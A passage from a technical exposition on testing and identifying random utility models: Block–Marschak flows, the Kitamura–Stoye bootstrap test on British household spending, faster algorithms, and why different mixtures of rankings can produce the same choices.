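| {a, c} | 0.3 | 0.2 to {c}; 0.1 to {a} |
| {a, b} | 0.2 | 0.1 to {b}; 0.1 to {a} |
| {a} | 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.2 to the empty set |
| {b} | 0.25 + 0.1 | 0.35 to the empty set |
| {c} | 0.25 + 0.2 | 0.45 to the empty set |

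At each set between the full set and the empty set, the inflow equals the outflow. Saito proves this using only the fact that the choice probabilities on each menu add up to 1. The outflow from A is the sum of q(x, A) over the options x in A, which contains the terms

(−1)^(|B∖A|) × (the share that picks something in A from B)

for all menus B that contain A. We can replace the share in brackets by 1 minus the share that picks something outside A. The ones cancel, since as many menus get a plus as a minus. What remains is a sum over the options y outside A, and the terms for each y add up to q(y, A∪{y}), which is the flow into A along the arrow that removes y.

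So the flows balance even when no mixture fits the data. A mixture can fail to fit only if some flow is negative, like the −0.25 in the example with dates.

If no flow is negative, we can construct a mixture by splitting the flow into paths:

1. Find a path from the full set to the empty set on which every arrow has a positive flow. As long as any flow remains, there is such a path, because whatever flows into a set also flows out.
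2. Give the corresponding ranking a weight equal to the smallest flow on the path.
3. Subtract this weight from every arrow on the path. The flows still balance, none is negative, and at least one more arrow is now empty.
4. Repeat until no flow remains.

In the second canteen, the path for a, b, c has flows of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.45, so this ranking gets a weight of 0.25, the smallest of the three. Subtracting 0.25 from each flow leaves 0.25, 0 and 0.2. The path for a, c, b then has flows of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, so that ranking also gets a weight of 0.25. Four more steps give the other weights in the table above.

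The weights add up to 1, because that is the total flow out of the full set. They also generate the observed choice probabilities. The paths that use the arrow from A to A∖{x} belong to the rankings that put everything outside A above x and x above the rest of A, so those rankings have total weight q(x, A). Summing q(x, B) over the menus B that contain A therefore gives the total weight of the rankings that pick x from A. We saw earlier that this sum equals P_A(x), which proves the harder direction of Falmagne's theorem.

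Doignon and Saito trace the splitting argument to a general theorem about network flows by Gallai (1958) and by Ford and Fulkerson (1962). The paths are the corners of the polytope in the previous section, and the requirement that no flow be negative describes its faces.

### What complete data always fix

With n options, (n − k)! × (k − 1)! rankings share each arrow that leaves a set of k options. For three options and k = 2, only one ranking uses each arrow, which is why the recovery worked. With four options, at least two rankings share every arrow, and a later section shows how the mixture can then fail to be unique.

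The total weight on each arrow is still identified. As Turansick explains, Falmagne's result implies that a mixture fits complete data exactly when the rankings whose paths use the arrow from A to A∖{x} have total weight q(x, A). A ranking's path uses that arrow when the upper set of x consists of x and everything outside A. Complete data therefore fix, for every option and every set containing it, the share of people for whom that set is the option's upper set. Two mixtures give the same choice probabilities on every menu exactly when they agree on all these shares.

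An option whose upper set has three members is in third place, so adding up an option's polynomials over all upper sets of a given size gives the share of people who rank it in that place. In the second canteen, apples come first for 50% of customers, second for 30% and last for 20%. With any number of options, the data also determine how many people rank a first and b second, and how many rank c second to last and d last, but they may not determine how many people do both.

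### Using the polynomials instead of the axiom

There are n × 2^(n−1) polynomials for n options, one for each arrow. Observing more menus can make the conditions simpler. With six options, the conditions for complete data consist of 192 inequalities, far fewer than for pairwise data.

A negative polynomial is also easier to interpret than a violation of the McFadden–Richter axiom, because it corresponds to one option and one menu, and the observer can see which choice probabilities produced it.

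Unlike the axiom, the polynomials cannot be used to test pairwise data alone. If we apply the formula for q(x, {x, y}) and leave out the terms for unobserved menus, only P_xy(x) ≥ 0 remains, which is always true. Turansick and Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, solve this by treating the choice probabilities on those menus as unknowns. The data are rationalizable exactly when some values for the unknowns make every polynomial non-negative.

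In Border's cyclic example, x is chosen over y, y over z and z over x with the same share α, and the shares on the menu of all three are unknown. Since x has a share of α against y and 1 − α against z, regularity limits its share on the full menu to the smaller of these two numbers. The same limit applies to y and z. The three shares must add up to 1, so the limit must be at least 1/3, and α must lie between 1/3 and 2/3. The axiom gave the same bounds.

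Chang and colleagues use this approach to speed up tests of the random utility model. For choices among 25 options, their test took about 25 minutes, compared with 57 hours for the best earlier method. The gain comes partly from having fewer variables and partly from algorithms that exploit the regular pattern of signs in the polynomials and run on graphics processors. Standard software given the same formulation was not comparably fast. The number of variables still grows exponentially with the number of options, reaching about 16 billion for 30 options, so memory eventually limits the method.

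In real data, sampling errors accumulate because some polynomials combine many estimated choice probabilities. With ten options, the share that ranks a given option last depends on 511 estimated probabilities. Suppose all rankings are equally common, so that this share is 0.1, and a separate group of 1,000 people chooses from each menu. The standard error of the estimated share is then about 0.28, so the estimate could easily be negative even though a mixture generated every choice.

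## The Kitamura–Stoye test

Sampling error alone can produce violations of the conditions in the last two sections, so a statistical test is needed to determine whether a violation is too large to be due to chance. Kitamura and Stoye (2018) developed such a test for household purchase data in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*.

Their data come from a survey of a new sample of households each year. Prices change between years, so each year has its own budget, which serves as a menu. But a household can divide its money among goods in infinitely many ways, and the theory described so far applies to a finite set of options. The test therefore begins by sorting the possible purchases into a finite number of groups.

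### Cutting budgets into patches

Suppose every household has 12 pounds a week to spend on bread and milk. In the first year, a loaf costs 1 pound and a bottle of milk costs 2 pounds. In the second year, the prices are swapped. Kitamura and Stoye assume that households want more of each good, so each household spends all 12 pounds, and the bundles it might buy in a given year form a straight line on a graph of loaves against bottles. The lines for the two years cross at four loaves and four bottles.

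If a household buys more milk than bread in the first year, when milk is expensive, its bundle would cost less than 12 pounds at second-year prices. It could buy the same bundle in the second year and have money left over, so it must be better off that year. By the same reasoning, a household that buys more bread than milk in the second year, when bread is expensive, must be better off in the first year. No household with a fixed ranking of bundles can make both choices.

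The argument depends only on which side of the crossing point each bundle lies. With more goods the lines become planes, and with more years each plane may cross several others. A patch is the largest possible piece of one budget plane that lies entirely above or entirely below each of the other planes. Choosing either of two bundles on the same patch reveals the same preferences between budgets, so the test needs only the share of households that choose a bundle on each patch. The distribution of choices within a patch cannot contradict the model. Bundles exactly on a crossing can be ignored if demand varies continuously, since almost nobody buys them. McFadden's 2005 paper already contained the idea of patches, but not a way to test the model with them.

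### The matrix of rational types

A choice type picks one patch from each budget. The bread and milk example has four choice types, and we have just ruled out one. The other three are the columns of a matrix A:

| Patch | Mostly milk in both years | Mostly bread in both years | Mostly the cheaper good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1, more milk | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1, more bread | 0 | 1 | 1 |
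| Year 2, more bread | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 2, more milk | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Let π list the share of households on each patch, and let ν list the weights on the types. The random utility model holds exactly when π = Aν for some ν with no negative entries. In this example, the share that buys mostly milk in year 1 is the weight on the first type, and the share that buys mostly bread in year 2 is the weight on the second. These two shares must therefore add up to at most 1, which is the only restriction the model places on the data.

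The test doesn't need a separate requirement that the weights add up to 1. Each column of A has a single 1 for each budget, and the shares on each budget add up to 1, so the weights must too. Without the requirement, the set of all possible Aν is a cone starting at the origin, and the polytope of rationalizable choice probabilities is a slice through it. Kitamura and Stoye's method for finding a critical value depends on replacing the polytope with this cone.

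With three or more budgets, checking them in pairs is not enough. Another of Kitamura and Stoye's examples has three goods and three years, and each year a different good costs twice as much as the other two. Each budget plane crosses both of the others, which divide it into four patches, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choice types. For each type, an arrow goes from one budget to another whenever the bundle chosen from the second lies below the first, which means that the household is better off with the first. The type is rational if the arrows never form a cycle, and only 25 of the 64 types are rational. Two of the excluded types have no contradiction between any pair of budgets, but their arrows form a cycle through all three.

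The number of candidate types grows quickly with the number of budgets and can reach 4.4 trillion with seven. Kitamura and Stoye build types one budget at a time and drop a partial type, along with every type that extends it, as soon as its arrows form a cycle. In the worst case, this search still visits about 18 billion partial or complete types, but real budgets usually overlap much less than in that case.

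### Distance from the cone

The test statistic measures how far the estimated shares π̂ are from the cone. With N observations in total,

J_N = N × the minimum over ν ≥ 0 of (π̂ − Aν)′ Ω (π̂ − Aν),

where Ω is a diagonal matrix of positive weights on the patches. If these weights are all 1, J_N is N times the squared distance from π̂ to the nearest point of the cone. It is zero when the estimated shares are themselves rationalizable.

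Suppose we survey 1,000 households in each year of the bread and milk example. In year 1, 55% of them buy mostly milk, and in year 2, 50% buy mostly bread. These shares add up to 1.05, which is above the limit of 1. The nearest point in the cone has shares of 52.5% and 47.5%. Each of the four patch shares differs from its estimate by 0.025, so the squared distance is 4 × 0.025² = 0.0025, and J_N is 2,000 × 0.0025 = 5.

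The cone is convex, so it has exactly one point nearest the data, but usually many sets of weights produce that point. The three-budget example has 25 weights and only 12 patch shares to determine them. In the British survey data below, there are up to 336,467 weights and 78 shares. The calculation therefore measures how close the best-fitting mixtures come to the data, but does not identify which of them describes the population.

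### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

To decide whether J_N is surprisingly large, we need to know how it varies across samples when the model is true. The standard tool is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed one and recalculates the statistic for each. But if the observed shares lie outside the cone, the new samples come from a population in which the model is false. An obvious remedy is to shift the new samples to centre them on the nearest point in the cone.

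This works in the bread and milk example, where there is only one limit to violate, but it can fail when there are several. Suppose the true shares lie exactly on two limits, and the sample happens to cross the first but stay well within the second. The nearest point in the cone then lies on only the first limit, so bootstrap samples centred there rarely cross the second, although samples from the true population often would. The simulated statistics are therefore too small, and the test rejects a true model too often.

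Assuming that the true shares sit on every limit at once is cautious, but it makes real violations harder to detect. Econometricians usually treat only the limits that the data nearly reach as binding. This requires a list of the limits, which are the faces of the cone, and computing them from the columns of A is as impractical as finding the polytope's faces from its corners.

### Cone tightening

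Their solution is to shrink the cone by requiring every rational type to have some weight. If there are H types, each must have a weight of at least τ/H, where τ is a small positive number called the tuning parameter. Kitamura and Stoye prove that this moves every inequality limit inwards by a positive amount, even though nobody has written the limits down. The test then has four steps:

1. Find the point in the tightened cone that is nearest to the estimated shares.
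2. Draw bootstrap samples and shift their shares so that they centre on this point.
3. For each bootstrap sample, calculate N times the squared distance to the tightened cone.
4. Reject the model at the 5% level if J_N is larger than 95% of these simulated values.

After tightening, a limit that the estimated shares satisfy by only a small margin passes through the new centre, so the bootstrap samples cross it about as often as they should. In the bread and milk example, the third type must now have a weight of at least τ/3, which lowers the limit on the sum of the two shares from 1 to 1 − τ/3.

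The tuning parameter must shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sampling error, so that the tightening is large enough to cover any gap due to chance. For simple data, Kitamura and Stoye suggest τ = √(log n / n), where n is the number of observations on the budget with the fewest. With 1,000 observations per budget, τ is about 0.083, and the limit in the example becomes 0.972.

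Kitamura and Stoye prove that in large samples the test rejects a true model at a rate no higher than the chosen significance level, wherever in the cone the true shares lie. The proof requires Ω to be diagonal. With other weighting matrices, tightening could loosen some limits relative to others, and a limit that should bind might then stop binding.

### Simulated samples

Kitamura and Stoye tried the test on simulated data from the example with three goods and three budgets. They chose one set of true shares inside the cone and three outside it, so that the straight line from the inside point to each outside point crossed the boundary halfway. At each of 11 evenly spaced points on every line, they drew 500 samples of between 100 and 1,000 people per budget and tested at the 5% level.

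The test rejected the model at the inside point in 0.2% of the samples with 100 people per budget and in none of the larger samples. The table gives the rejection rates at the boundary, where they should be 5%, and at the outside points, where they should be as high as possible.

| Limits at the boundary point | Boundary, 100 people | Boundary, 1,000 people | Outside, 100 people | Outside, 1,000 people |
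| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One binding, three close | 2.4% | 5.8% | 33.4% | 98.4% |
| One binding, three closer | 1.6% | 5.8% | 20.0% | 97.4% |
| Three binding, two fairly close | 5.2% | 5.2% | 93.4% | 100% |

With 100 people per budget, the test is conservative when only one limit binds, and it misses most of the violations in the first two rows, but with 1,000 people per budget it detects nearly all of them. These violations are hard to detect because the outside points break only a limit that involves all three budgets. Comparing the budgets in pairs would miss them however large the sample.

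The last row is the difficult case for the ordinary bootstrap because a single sample rarely reaches all three binding limits. When Kitamura and Stoye set τ to zero in this case, the test rejected too often.

This example is small enough for its limits to be known, so Kitamura and Stoye could also run a standard test that uses the list of limits. At the outside point in the first row, with 100 people per budget, the standard test rejected 10% of the time and cone tightening rejected 33.4% of the time. With 1,000 people per budget, the two rejection rates were almost equal. Kitamura and Stoye warn against reading much into the comparison, because each test has its own tuning parameter and measure of distance.

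### British household spending, 1975–1999

The real data come from the U.K. Family Expenditure Survey. Kitamura and Stoye used households with a car and at least one child, for a total of 26,341 observations over 25 years. The yearly count ranges from 715 in 1997 to 1,509 in 1975. They first divided spending into food, services and other nondurable goods. They then separated clothing from the other nondurables to get four goods, and alcoholic drinks to get five.

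Households spend different amounts, so there is no single budget for a year. Kitamura and Stoye took the budget at each year's median spending and estimated the patch shares there by fitting a smooth curve to the purchases of households with different levels of spending. They also used household income as an instrument for total spending, which may depend on a household's tastes.

Kitamura and Stoye could not test all 25 years together because there would have been too many types. Instead, they tested every block of seven consecutive years with three, four and five goods, and every block of eight consecutive years with three goods. The largest matrix had 78 rows and 336,467 columns. Computing a matrix took up to an hour, and the two sets of results took a few days on a 32-node computer cluster.

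The table shows some of the seven-year blocks. The last column gives the number of rational types with three and with five goods.

| Years | p-value, 3 goods | p-value, 4 goods | p-value, 5 goods | Rational types, 3 and 5 goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975–81 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 6,409 and 53,816 |
| 1976–82 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 4,209 and 82,507 |
| 1979–85 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 5,628 and 313,440 |
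| 1983–89 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 14 and 31 |
| 1989–95 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 840 and 336,467 |
| 1993–99 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 3 and 63 |

In 67 of the 75 tests, the estimated shares were outside the cone. But the lowest p-value was 0.13, so none of these violations was statistically significant. The tests are far from independent, since neighbouring blocks have most of their years in common.

The estimates often fall slightly outside the cone. To see why, Kitamura and Stoye examined the eight-year block 1984–91, where J_N is only 0.072. The cause was a pair of budgets, the fifth and the eighth, which are like the two years in the bread and milk example. Two shares that should add up to at most 1 had an estimated sum of 1.006. When prices change only slightly from one budget to another, demand also changes slightly, and such sums are just below 1 in the population. Because the shares for different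 years come from separate samples, small errors often push the estimated sum above 1. With seven or eight budgets that all cross each other, this has many chances to happen.

The test was also much more demanding in some periods than in others. Budgets tended to move outwards over time as households spent more, and a budget that lies wholly outside another does not cross it. In 1993–99 with three goods, the seven budgets have only nine patches, so just one pair of budgets crosses. The test then only checks whether two shares add up to more than 1, and passing it is weak evidence for the model. The blocks with hundreds of thousands of rational types have many more crossings, so their p-values of around 0.3 are stronger evidence.

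Adding goods can make a rejection more or less likely. With more goods, budgets can cross in more ways, so there may be more restrictions to violate. But if the population satisfies the new restrictions, they only add noise, which can make a rejection less likely.

### Column generation

The main practical obstacle is the size of the matrix A. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2021), Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock estimated the number of rational types for longer blocks of the same survey with three goods. They found at most about 18,000 types for seven years, up to 75 million for ten years, and up to 6.5 × 10²⁰ for twenty years. They use column generation to avoid listing every type.

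The algorithm starts with a few types and finds the mixture of them that comes closest to the data. It scores each patch by subtracting the fitted share from the estimated share, so a patch has a positive score if the mixture assigns too few households to it. The algorithm then looks for the rational type whose patches have the highest total score. If this total exceeds the mixture's own score, adding the type will improve the fit, so the algorithm adds it and repeats these steps. If no type does better, the current mixture is as close to the data as any mixture of the rational types can be. Usually only a small fraction of the types enter the calculation.

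Finding the highest-scoring type is still hard. For pairwise choices, it is the linear ordering problem from the section on the McFadden–Richter axiom. Smeulders and colleagues prove that computing J_N for consumer budgets is NP-hard in general, so column generation will also be slow on some data sets.

Cone tightening creates another difficulty because it gives every type some weight, while column generation leaves most types out. Smeulders and colleagues show that a minimum weight on a smaller group of types is enough, provided that for every face of the cone, the group includes at least one type that does not lie on that face. An earlier draft, *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Smeulders 2018), used 1,000 rational types for this purpose, generated partly at random.

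They also save time in the bootstrap. A p-value depends only on how many simulated statistics exceed J_N, so the algorithm can stop computing a statistic once it is clear whether it will exceed J_N. Together with a quick approximate search for new types, this cut the computing time for the first few seven-year blocks to about a third.

The results hardly changed. For 1975–81 with three goods, the *Supplement to "Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models"* (2021) reports a J_N of 3.86 and a p-value of 0.35, compared with Kitamura and Stoye's 3.67 and 0.38. For 1976–82, it reports 11.77 and 0.13, compared with 11.6 and 0.14.

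### All 25 years at once

Column generation made longer blocks possible, but running the test on the full survey still took hours. To speed up the search for new types, Chang and colleagues take the network described in the section on Block–Marschak polynomials and adapt it to household budgets.

A household's budgets can be ranked by how well off each makes it. The bundle it buys from the best budget must lie above all the other budgets, since otherwise one of them would make it better off. Once that budget is removed, the same is true of the next one in the ranking. Each rational type is a path through a network whose nodes are the sets of budgets removed so far. When several patches are possible at a step, several arrows connect the same two nodes. Finding the highest-scoring type is therefore a shortest-path problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

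With 25 budgets there could be more than 33 million nodes, but only 686 can occur in the survey, because a budget that lies wholly inside another can never come before it on the list. On the full 25 years with three goods, Chang and colleagues' test took 49 seconds, while column generation with the older search took 9.6 hours.

The p-value was 0.501, so the data do not reject the model even when all 25 years have to fit a single mixture. Chang and colleagues replaced cone tightening with another bootstrap correction, the numerical delta method. It enlarges the sampling errors, measures how much the distance from the cone changes, and scales the result back down. The method doesn't need to put weight on every type and, like cone tightening, is valid near the boundary in large samples.

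*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), however, reports evidence against random utility in a subset of the survey data, and in favour of a model that drops transitivity. A later section covers this model.

### Testing with the faces of the cone

Turansick bases his test on the previous section's method of filling in the choice probabilities for unobserved menus, but treats the Block–Marschak polynomials as the unknowns. The data pass the test if some nonnegative values of these polynomials reproduce the observed choice probabilities and make the flows they describe balance at every unobserved menu.

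The unknowns are chosen to fit a bootstrap test that Fang, Santos, Shaikh and Torgovitsky developed in *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (2020). It tests whether a system of linear equations has a solution without negative entries. The test would not apply directly if the unknowns were the missing choice probabilities, because the system would also contain inequalities between combinations of them. With the polynomials as unknowns, each inequality only requires one unknown to be nonnegative.

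The savings come from the size of the matrix. Turansick compares the two approaches when the observer has seen every menu:

| Options | Rankings | Rows in Turansick's matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 5 | 120 | 80 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,120 |
| 15 | about 1.3 trillion | 245,760 |

The method also covers household budgets, with the patches as the options. A household never chooses a patch when the same menu includes another patch that offers more of every good. No real budget would offer some of these menus, but the test can still use them because it fills in their choice probabilities.

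The approach requires finding the faces of the cone for complete data before the test can begin. Falmagne's theorem provides them for random utility, but for many other models of choice the only known description is a list of types, and Kitamura and Stoye's method is easier to apply to those models.

### Menus of separate options

The test does not need budgets. If the options are already discrete, each column of A corresponds to a ranking, and no patches are needed. Mark Dean, Dilip Ravindran and Jörg Stoye used the test to study choice overload, the tendency to fall back on a default when there are too many options. Regularity implies that, under random utility, the default can't become more popular as the menu grows. Their criterion for choice overload is that the test rejects random utility but not a model in which people may switch to the default on larger menus.

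Their pilot data cover 24 ordinary options and a default. The menus combine the default with each single option, each pair of options, and all 24 options, which makes 24 + 276 + 1 = 301 menus. The final version of their study used 12 ordinary options, largely because the computations for 24 were too slow. Chang and colleagues reanalyzed the pilot data with their faster algorithms and 10,000 bootstrap samples. The p-value was 0.139 using all the choices and 0.108 using only the share that picked the default, so neither test rejects random utility at the usual significance levels.

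They then checked how the number of options affects the test. They left out the full menu and drew 1,000 random sets of 12 ordinary options from the pilot data. The median p-value in these smaller tests was 0.423, and only a quarter of the p-values were below 0.212. The test with all 24 options gave a p-value of 0.143. Testing only 12 options would therefore usually have given weaker evidence against random utility than the full data do.

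Chang and colleagues also ran a much larger test with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They told each model to act as the buyer and choose an Apple Watch from menus drawn from a list of 18. The 8,807 menus included every pair and every set of three, and each model chose from each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order. These repeated choices by one model correspond to the reading of random utility in which a single chooser draws a new ranking on every occasion.

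The test rejected random utility for both models, with p-values of 0.000. The distance from the polytope was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Spread evenly over the menus, these distances are about 0.14 and 0.08 per menu. On a menu of two watches, a distance of 0.14 means 10% of the answers would have to switch from one watch to the other. The deviations are therefore substantial, and the large number of answers alone does not explain the rejections.

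### Interpreting a pass or a rejection

If the data pass the test, some mixture of rankings fits them about as well as sampling error allows. The survey results are then compatible with a population of perfectly consistent households, but they do not show which rankings these households have or how common each one is. This is still enough for some purposes. For example, a later section uses all the mixtures that fit to bound choices nobody has observed.

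A pass also does not rule out inconsistent households. In the bread and milk example, suppose that 20% of households buy mostly milk when milk is expensive and mostly bread when bread is expensive, which no ranking allows. The other 80% always buy mostly the cheaper good. The share buying mostly the expensive good is then 0.2 in each price situation, and the two shares sum to 0.4, below the limit of 1. The same shares would arise if 20% of households always bought mostly milk, 20% always bought mostly bread, and 60% bought mostly the cheaper good, so the data would pass even with an infinitely large sample.

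A rejection could mean that the random utility model is wrong or that one of the test's other assumptions is. For example, analysing food, services and nondurables on their own assumes that preferences among them do not depend on what else a household buys, and that the goods within each group can be treated as one. Kitamura and Stoye note that if the test rejects with three goods but not with four, the rejection might only mean that the grouping was wrong.

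The test can also go wrong if total spending is related to tastes. If people who love milk spend more than others in some years but not in others, the households at median spending will have different tastes from year to year, and their choices may look inconsistent even if every household has a fixed ranking. The correction with household income splits spending into the part that income predicts and a remainder. It assumes that spending is unrelated to tastes among households with the same remainder. If that is false, the test could reject a true model.

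Finally, all the samples must come from populations with the same mixture of preferences. Over 25 years, families change in size, age and background, and Kitamura and Stoye acknowledge such slow demographic change in their data. They propose comparing only households with similar characteristics and then averaging the results. In an experiment, researchers can more simply assign the menus at random.

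## Why different mixtures produce the same choices

When there are four or more options, choice probabilities that fit one mixture of rankings usually fit many. Peter Fishburn gave the standard example in a 1998 handbook chapter. Suppose two canteens, one in the north of a town and one in the south, serve apples (a), bananas (b), cherries (c) and dates (d). Their customers have these rankings, from best to worst:

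| Canteen | Half of the customers | The other half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | a, b, c, d | b, a, d, c |
| South | a, b, d, c | b, a, c, d |

Four fruits make 11 menus of two or more. Four of these menus contain both apples and bananas, and in both canteens half the customers take apples and half take bananas. Six menus contain either apples or bananas, but not both, along with cherries, dates or both, and everyone takes the apples or bananas. The last menu is cherries and dates, and customers in both canteens split evenly between them. The two canteens have no ranking in common, yet every menu produces the same shares in both.

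According to Caradonna and Turansick's *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (2024), economists had known since Pattanaik and Barbera's 1986 paper that the mixture might not be unique, but Fishburn gave the first explicit example.

### Two opinions that never meet

We can find every mixture that fits these shares. Nobody ever takes cherries or dates when apples or bananas are there, so everyone must rank both apples and bananas above both cherries and dates. Only the four rankings in the table do this. Half of the customers must prefer apples to bananas, and half must prefer cherries to dates. If t is the share of customers with the ranking a, b, c, d, the other three shares follow:

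| | Cherries over dates | Dates over cherries | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apples over bananas | t | 0.5 − t | 0.5 |
| Bananas over apples | 0.5 − t | t | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Any t from 0 to 0.5 fits. The north canteen has t = 0.5 and the south canteen has t = 0. Each value in between describes a blend of the two populations, with a share 2t of the customers from the north. At t = 0.25 all four rankings are equally common, and knowing whether a customer prefers apples or bananas does not help predict whether they prefer cherries or dates.

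Choices from the menus determine the totals of this table but not the entries, because no single choice reveals both opinions. A customer reveals a preference between cherries and dates only when apples and bananas are both missing from the menu, and that choice reveals nothing about apples and bananas. The same problem arises in Chambers and Echenique's example of a wine store and a cheese store.

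The difference between the mixtures matters if someone needs to know how tastes go together. Suppose each canteen wants to pack two kinds of lunch bag, one with an apple and cherries and the other with a banana and dates. In the north, every customer can find a bag with both the fruit they prefer between apples and bananas and the fruit they prefer between cherries and dates. In the south, each bag has only one of the customer's two preferred fruits. The south should pack apples with dates and bananas with cherries, but the canteens can't work out which bags to pack from choice shares on menus where each customer picks one fruit.

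### Counting the unknowns

A mixture of n options has n! weights. They add up to 1, so n! − 1 of them are free. On the data side, a menu of k options gives k − 1 free choice probabilities, since the last one is whatever remains. Adding these up over all the menus gives

n × 2^(n−1) − (2^n − 1) = (n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 1.

| Options | Free weights | Free probabilities | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
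| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 70 |
| 6 | 719 | 129 | 590 |
| 10 | 3,628,799 | 4,097 | 3,624,702 |

With three options the numbers match, which agrees with our recovery of all six weights in the section on Block–Marschak polynomials. With four options, six numbers are missing. The 24 rankings fall into six groups of four, one for each pair of options that can be the top two. Each group forms a table like the one above, with the order of the top two along one side and the order of the bottom two along the other. The data fix each table's row and column totals, because they determine, for example, how many people rank a first and b second. One number in each table stays free, which accounts for the six missing numbers.

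The count alone does not determine whether a particular mixture is unique. If all the customers have the same ranking, every choice probability is 0 or 1. No other mixture fits, whatever the number of options, because any change to the free numbers in the tables would make some weight negative.

### Paths that merge and split

Turansick worked out exactly which mixtures are unique when the observer has seen every menu. The result uses the flow diagram from the section on Block–Marschak polynomials, in which each ranking is a path from the full set of options to the empty set. In the north canteen, half of the flow goes through {b, c, d} and half through {a, c, d}. Both halves meet at {c, d}, where the flow splits again, half going to {d} and half to {c}.

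The south canteen has the same diagram. The only difference is who goes where after {c, d}. That point in the diagram is like a road junction with a traffic counter on each road. The counters record how many cars arrive and leave, but not which way any particular car turned.

Turansick proved that uniqueness fails essentially only in this way. A path is supported if every arrow on it has a positive flow. The mixture is unique if and only if no two supported paths merge and later split. Two paths do this if they arrive at the same set from different sets and afterwards leave for different sets. They may share several arrows before they split, unlike the paths in Fishburn's example.

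To see why such a pair rules out uniqueness, exchange the ends of the two paths after the point where they merge. This gives two new paths that use exactly the same arrows as the old ones. Of all these arrows, pick one with the smallest flow, r. It lies on one of the old paths and on one of the new paths. We can now split the flow into rankings in two ways:

- If we give weight r to the old path first, the arrow is empty, and the new path gets a weight of zero.
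- If we give weight r to the new path first, its weight is positive.

Either way, we can split the rest of the flow as in Fiorini's proof, which gives two different mixtures that fit the choice data.

If no two supported paths merge and later split, then on any supported path, every split comes before the first merger. Between the last split and the first merger, the path has at least one arrow that no other supported path uses. The flow on that arrow equals the weight of the path's ranking, so the data determine every weight.

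This also explains why choice data always identify the mixture when there are three options. Two paths that merge and split again need five levels of the diagram: a common start, a level where they differ, a common set, another level where they differ, and a common end. With three options, the diagram has only four levels.

### A test on pairs of rankings

Researchers rarely draw flow diagrams, so Turansick also gives a test that applies directly to a mixture. The mixture has rivals exactly when its support contains two rankings, π and π′, for which there are options x, y and z such that:

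- x and y are different, and both rankings place them above z
- the upper set of x in π is the same as the upper set of y in π′
- the upper set of z in π differs from the upper set of z in π′

Caradonna and Turansick call two rankings a separable pair if they agree on which options make up some top group but order both that group and the remaining options differently. For example, the rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c are a separable pair with {a, b} as the top group.

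A researcher who has found one mixture that fits, for instance by column generation, can check whether it is the only one by comparing its rankings two at a time. A population split between the ranking a, b, c, d and its reverse passes this check, because the two rankings have different top groups at every size below the full set. Extreme disagreement is therefore easier to recover from complete data than the partial disagreement in Fishburn's canteens.

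The test uses only the support, so changing the weights without changing the support never makes a non-unique mixture unique. The weights do affect how much rival mixtures can differ. Suppose that 99% of customers have the ranking a, b, c, d and 1% have b, a, d, c. The same choices would arise if 98% had a, b, c, d, 1% had a, b, d, c and 1% had b, a, c, d. The data still imply that at least 98% of customers have the ranking a, b, c, d.

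Turansick shows that complete choice data identify a mixture's support, the set of rankings people hold, only when they also identify the weights. Whenever two paths merge and split, the two ways of dividing the flow described above give positive weight to different sets of rankings.

We can also check uniqueness four options at a time. In a separable pair, the two rankings disagree about the order of two options in the top group and of two options below it. If we ignore the other options, the rankings of these four reproduce Fishburn's example, possibly with unequal weights. So if the mixture is unique on every set of four options, it is unique on the full set.

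The converse is false. Add elderberries (e) to the menu, and suppose that half of the customers have the ranking e, a, b, c, d and half have b, a, d, c, e. Without the elderberries, these are the customers of the north canteen, and other mixtures produce the same choices. The elderberries distinguish the two halves, because one half takes them whenever they are offered and the other takes them only when there is nothing else. When the menu is apples, bananas and elderberries, everyone in the second half takes bananas, and when it is cherries, dates and elderberries, they all take dates. So the same people prefer bananas to apples and dates to cherries, which could not be inferred from menus of the original four fruits.

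These theorems assume that the observer has seen choices from every menu. If some menus are missing, the same mixtures still fit, and others may fit too. Pairwise data, covered in a later section, do not identify the mixture even when there are only three options.

### Rivals to the logit model

A mixture has full support if it gives positive weight to every ranking. With four or more options, every such mixture contains separable pairs, so at least one other mixture produces the same choice probabilities. McClellon (2015) first pointed this out in *Unique Random Utility Representations*. Turansick adds that one can see this from the data alone, because if every Block–Marschak polynomial is strictly positive, every path is supported and the mixture is not unique.

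The mixture behind the logit model has full support, because its random terms can take any value and so can put the options in any order. Consider four fruits with equal scores. Logit then gives each of the 24 rankings a weight of 1/24. We can build a rival by doubling the weights of four rankings and removing four others:

| Rankings, best to worst | Weight in logit | Weight in the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
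| a, b, c, d; b, a, d, c; c, d, a, b; d, c, b, a | 1/24 each | 1/12 each |
| a, b, d, c; b, a, c, d; c, d, b, a; d, c, a, b | 1/24 each | 0 |
| The other 16 | 1/24 each | 1/24 each |

In both mixtures, the fruits on any menu are chosen equally often. But the share of the population that prefers both apples to bananas and cherries to dates is a quarter in the logit mixture and a third in the other.

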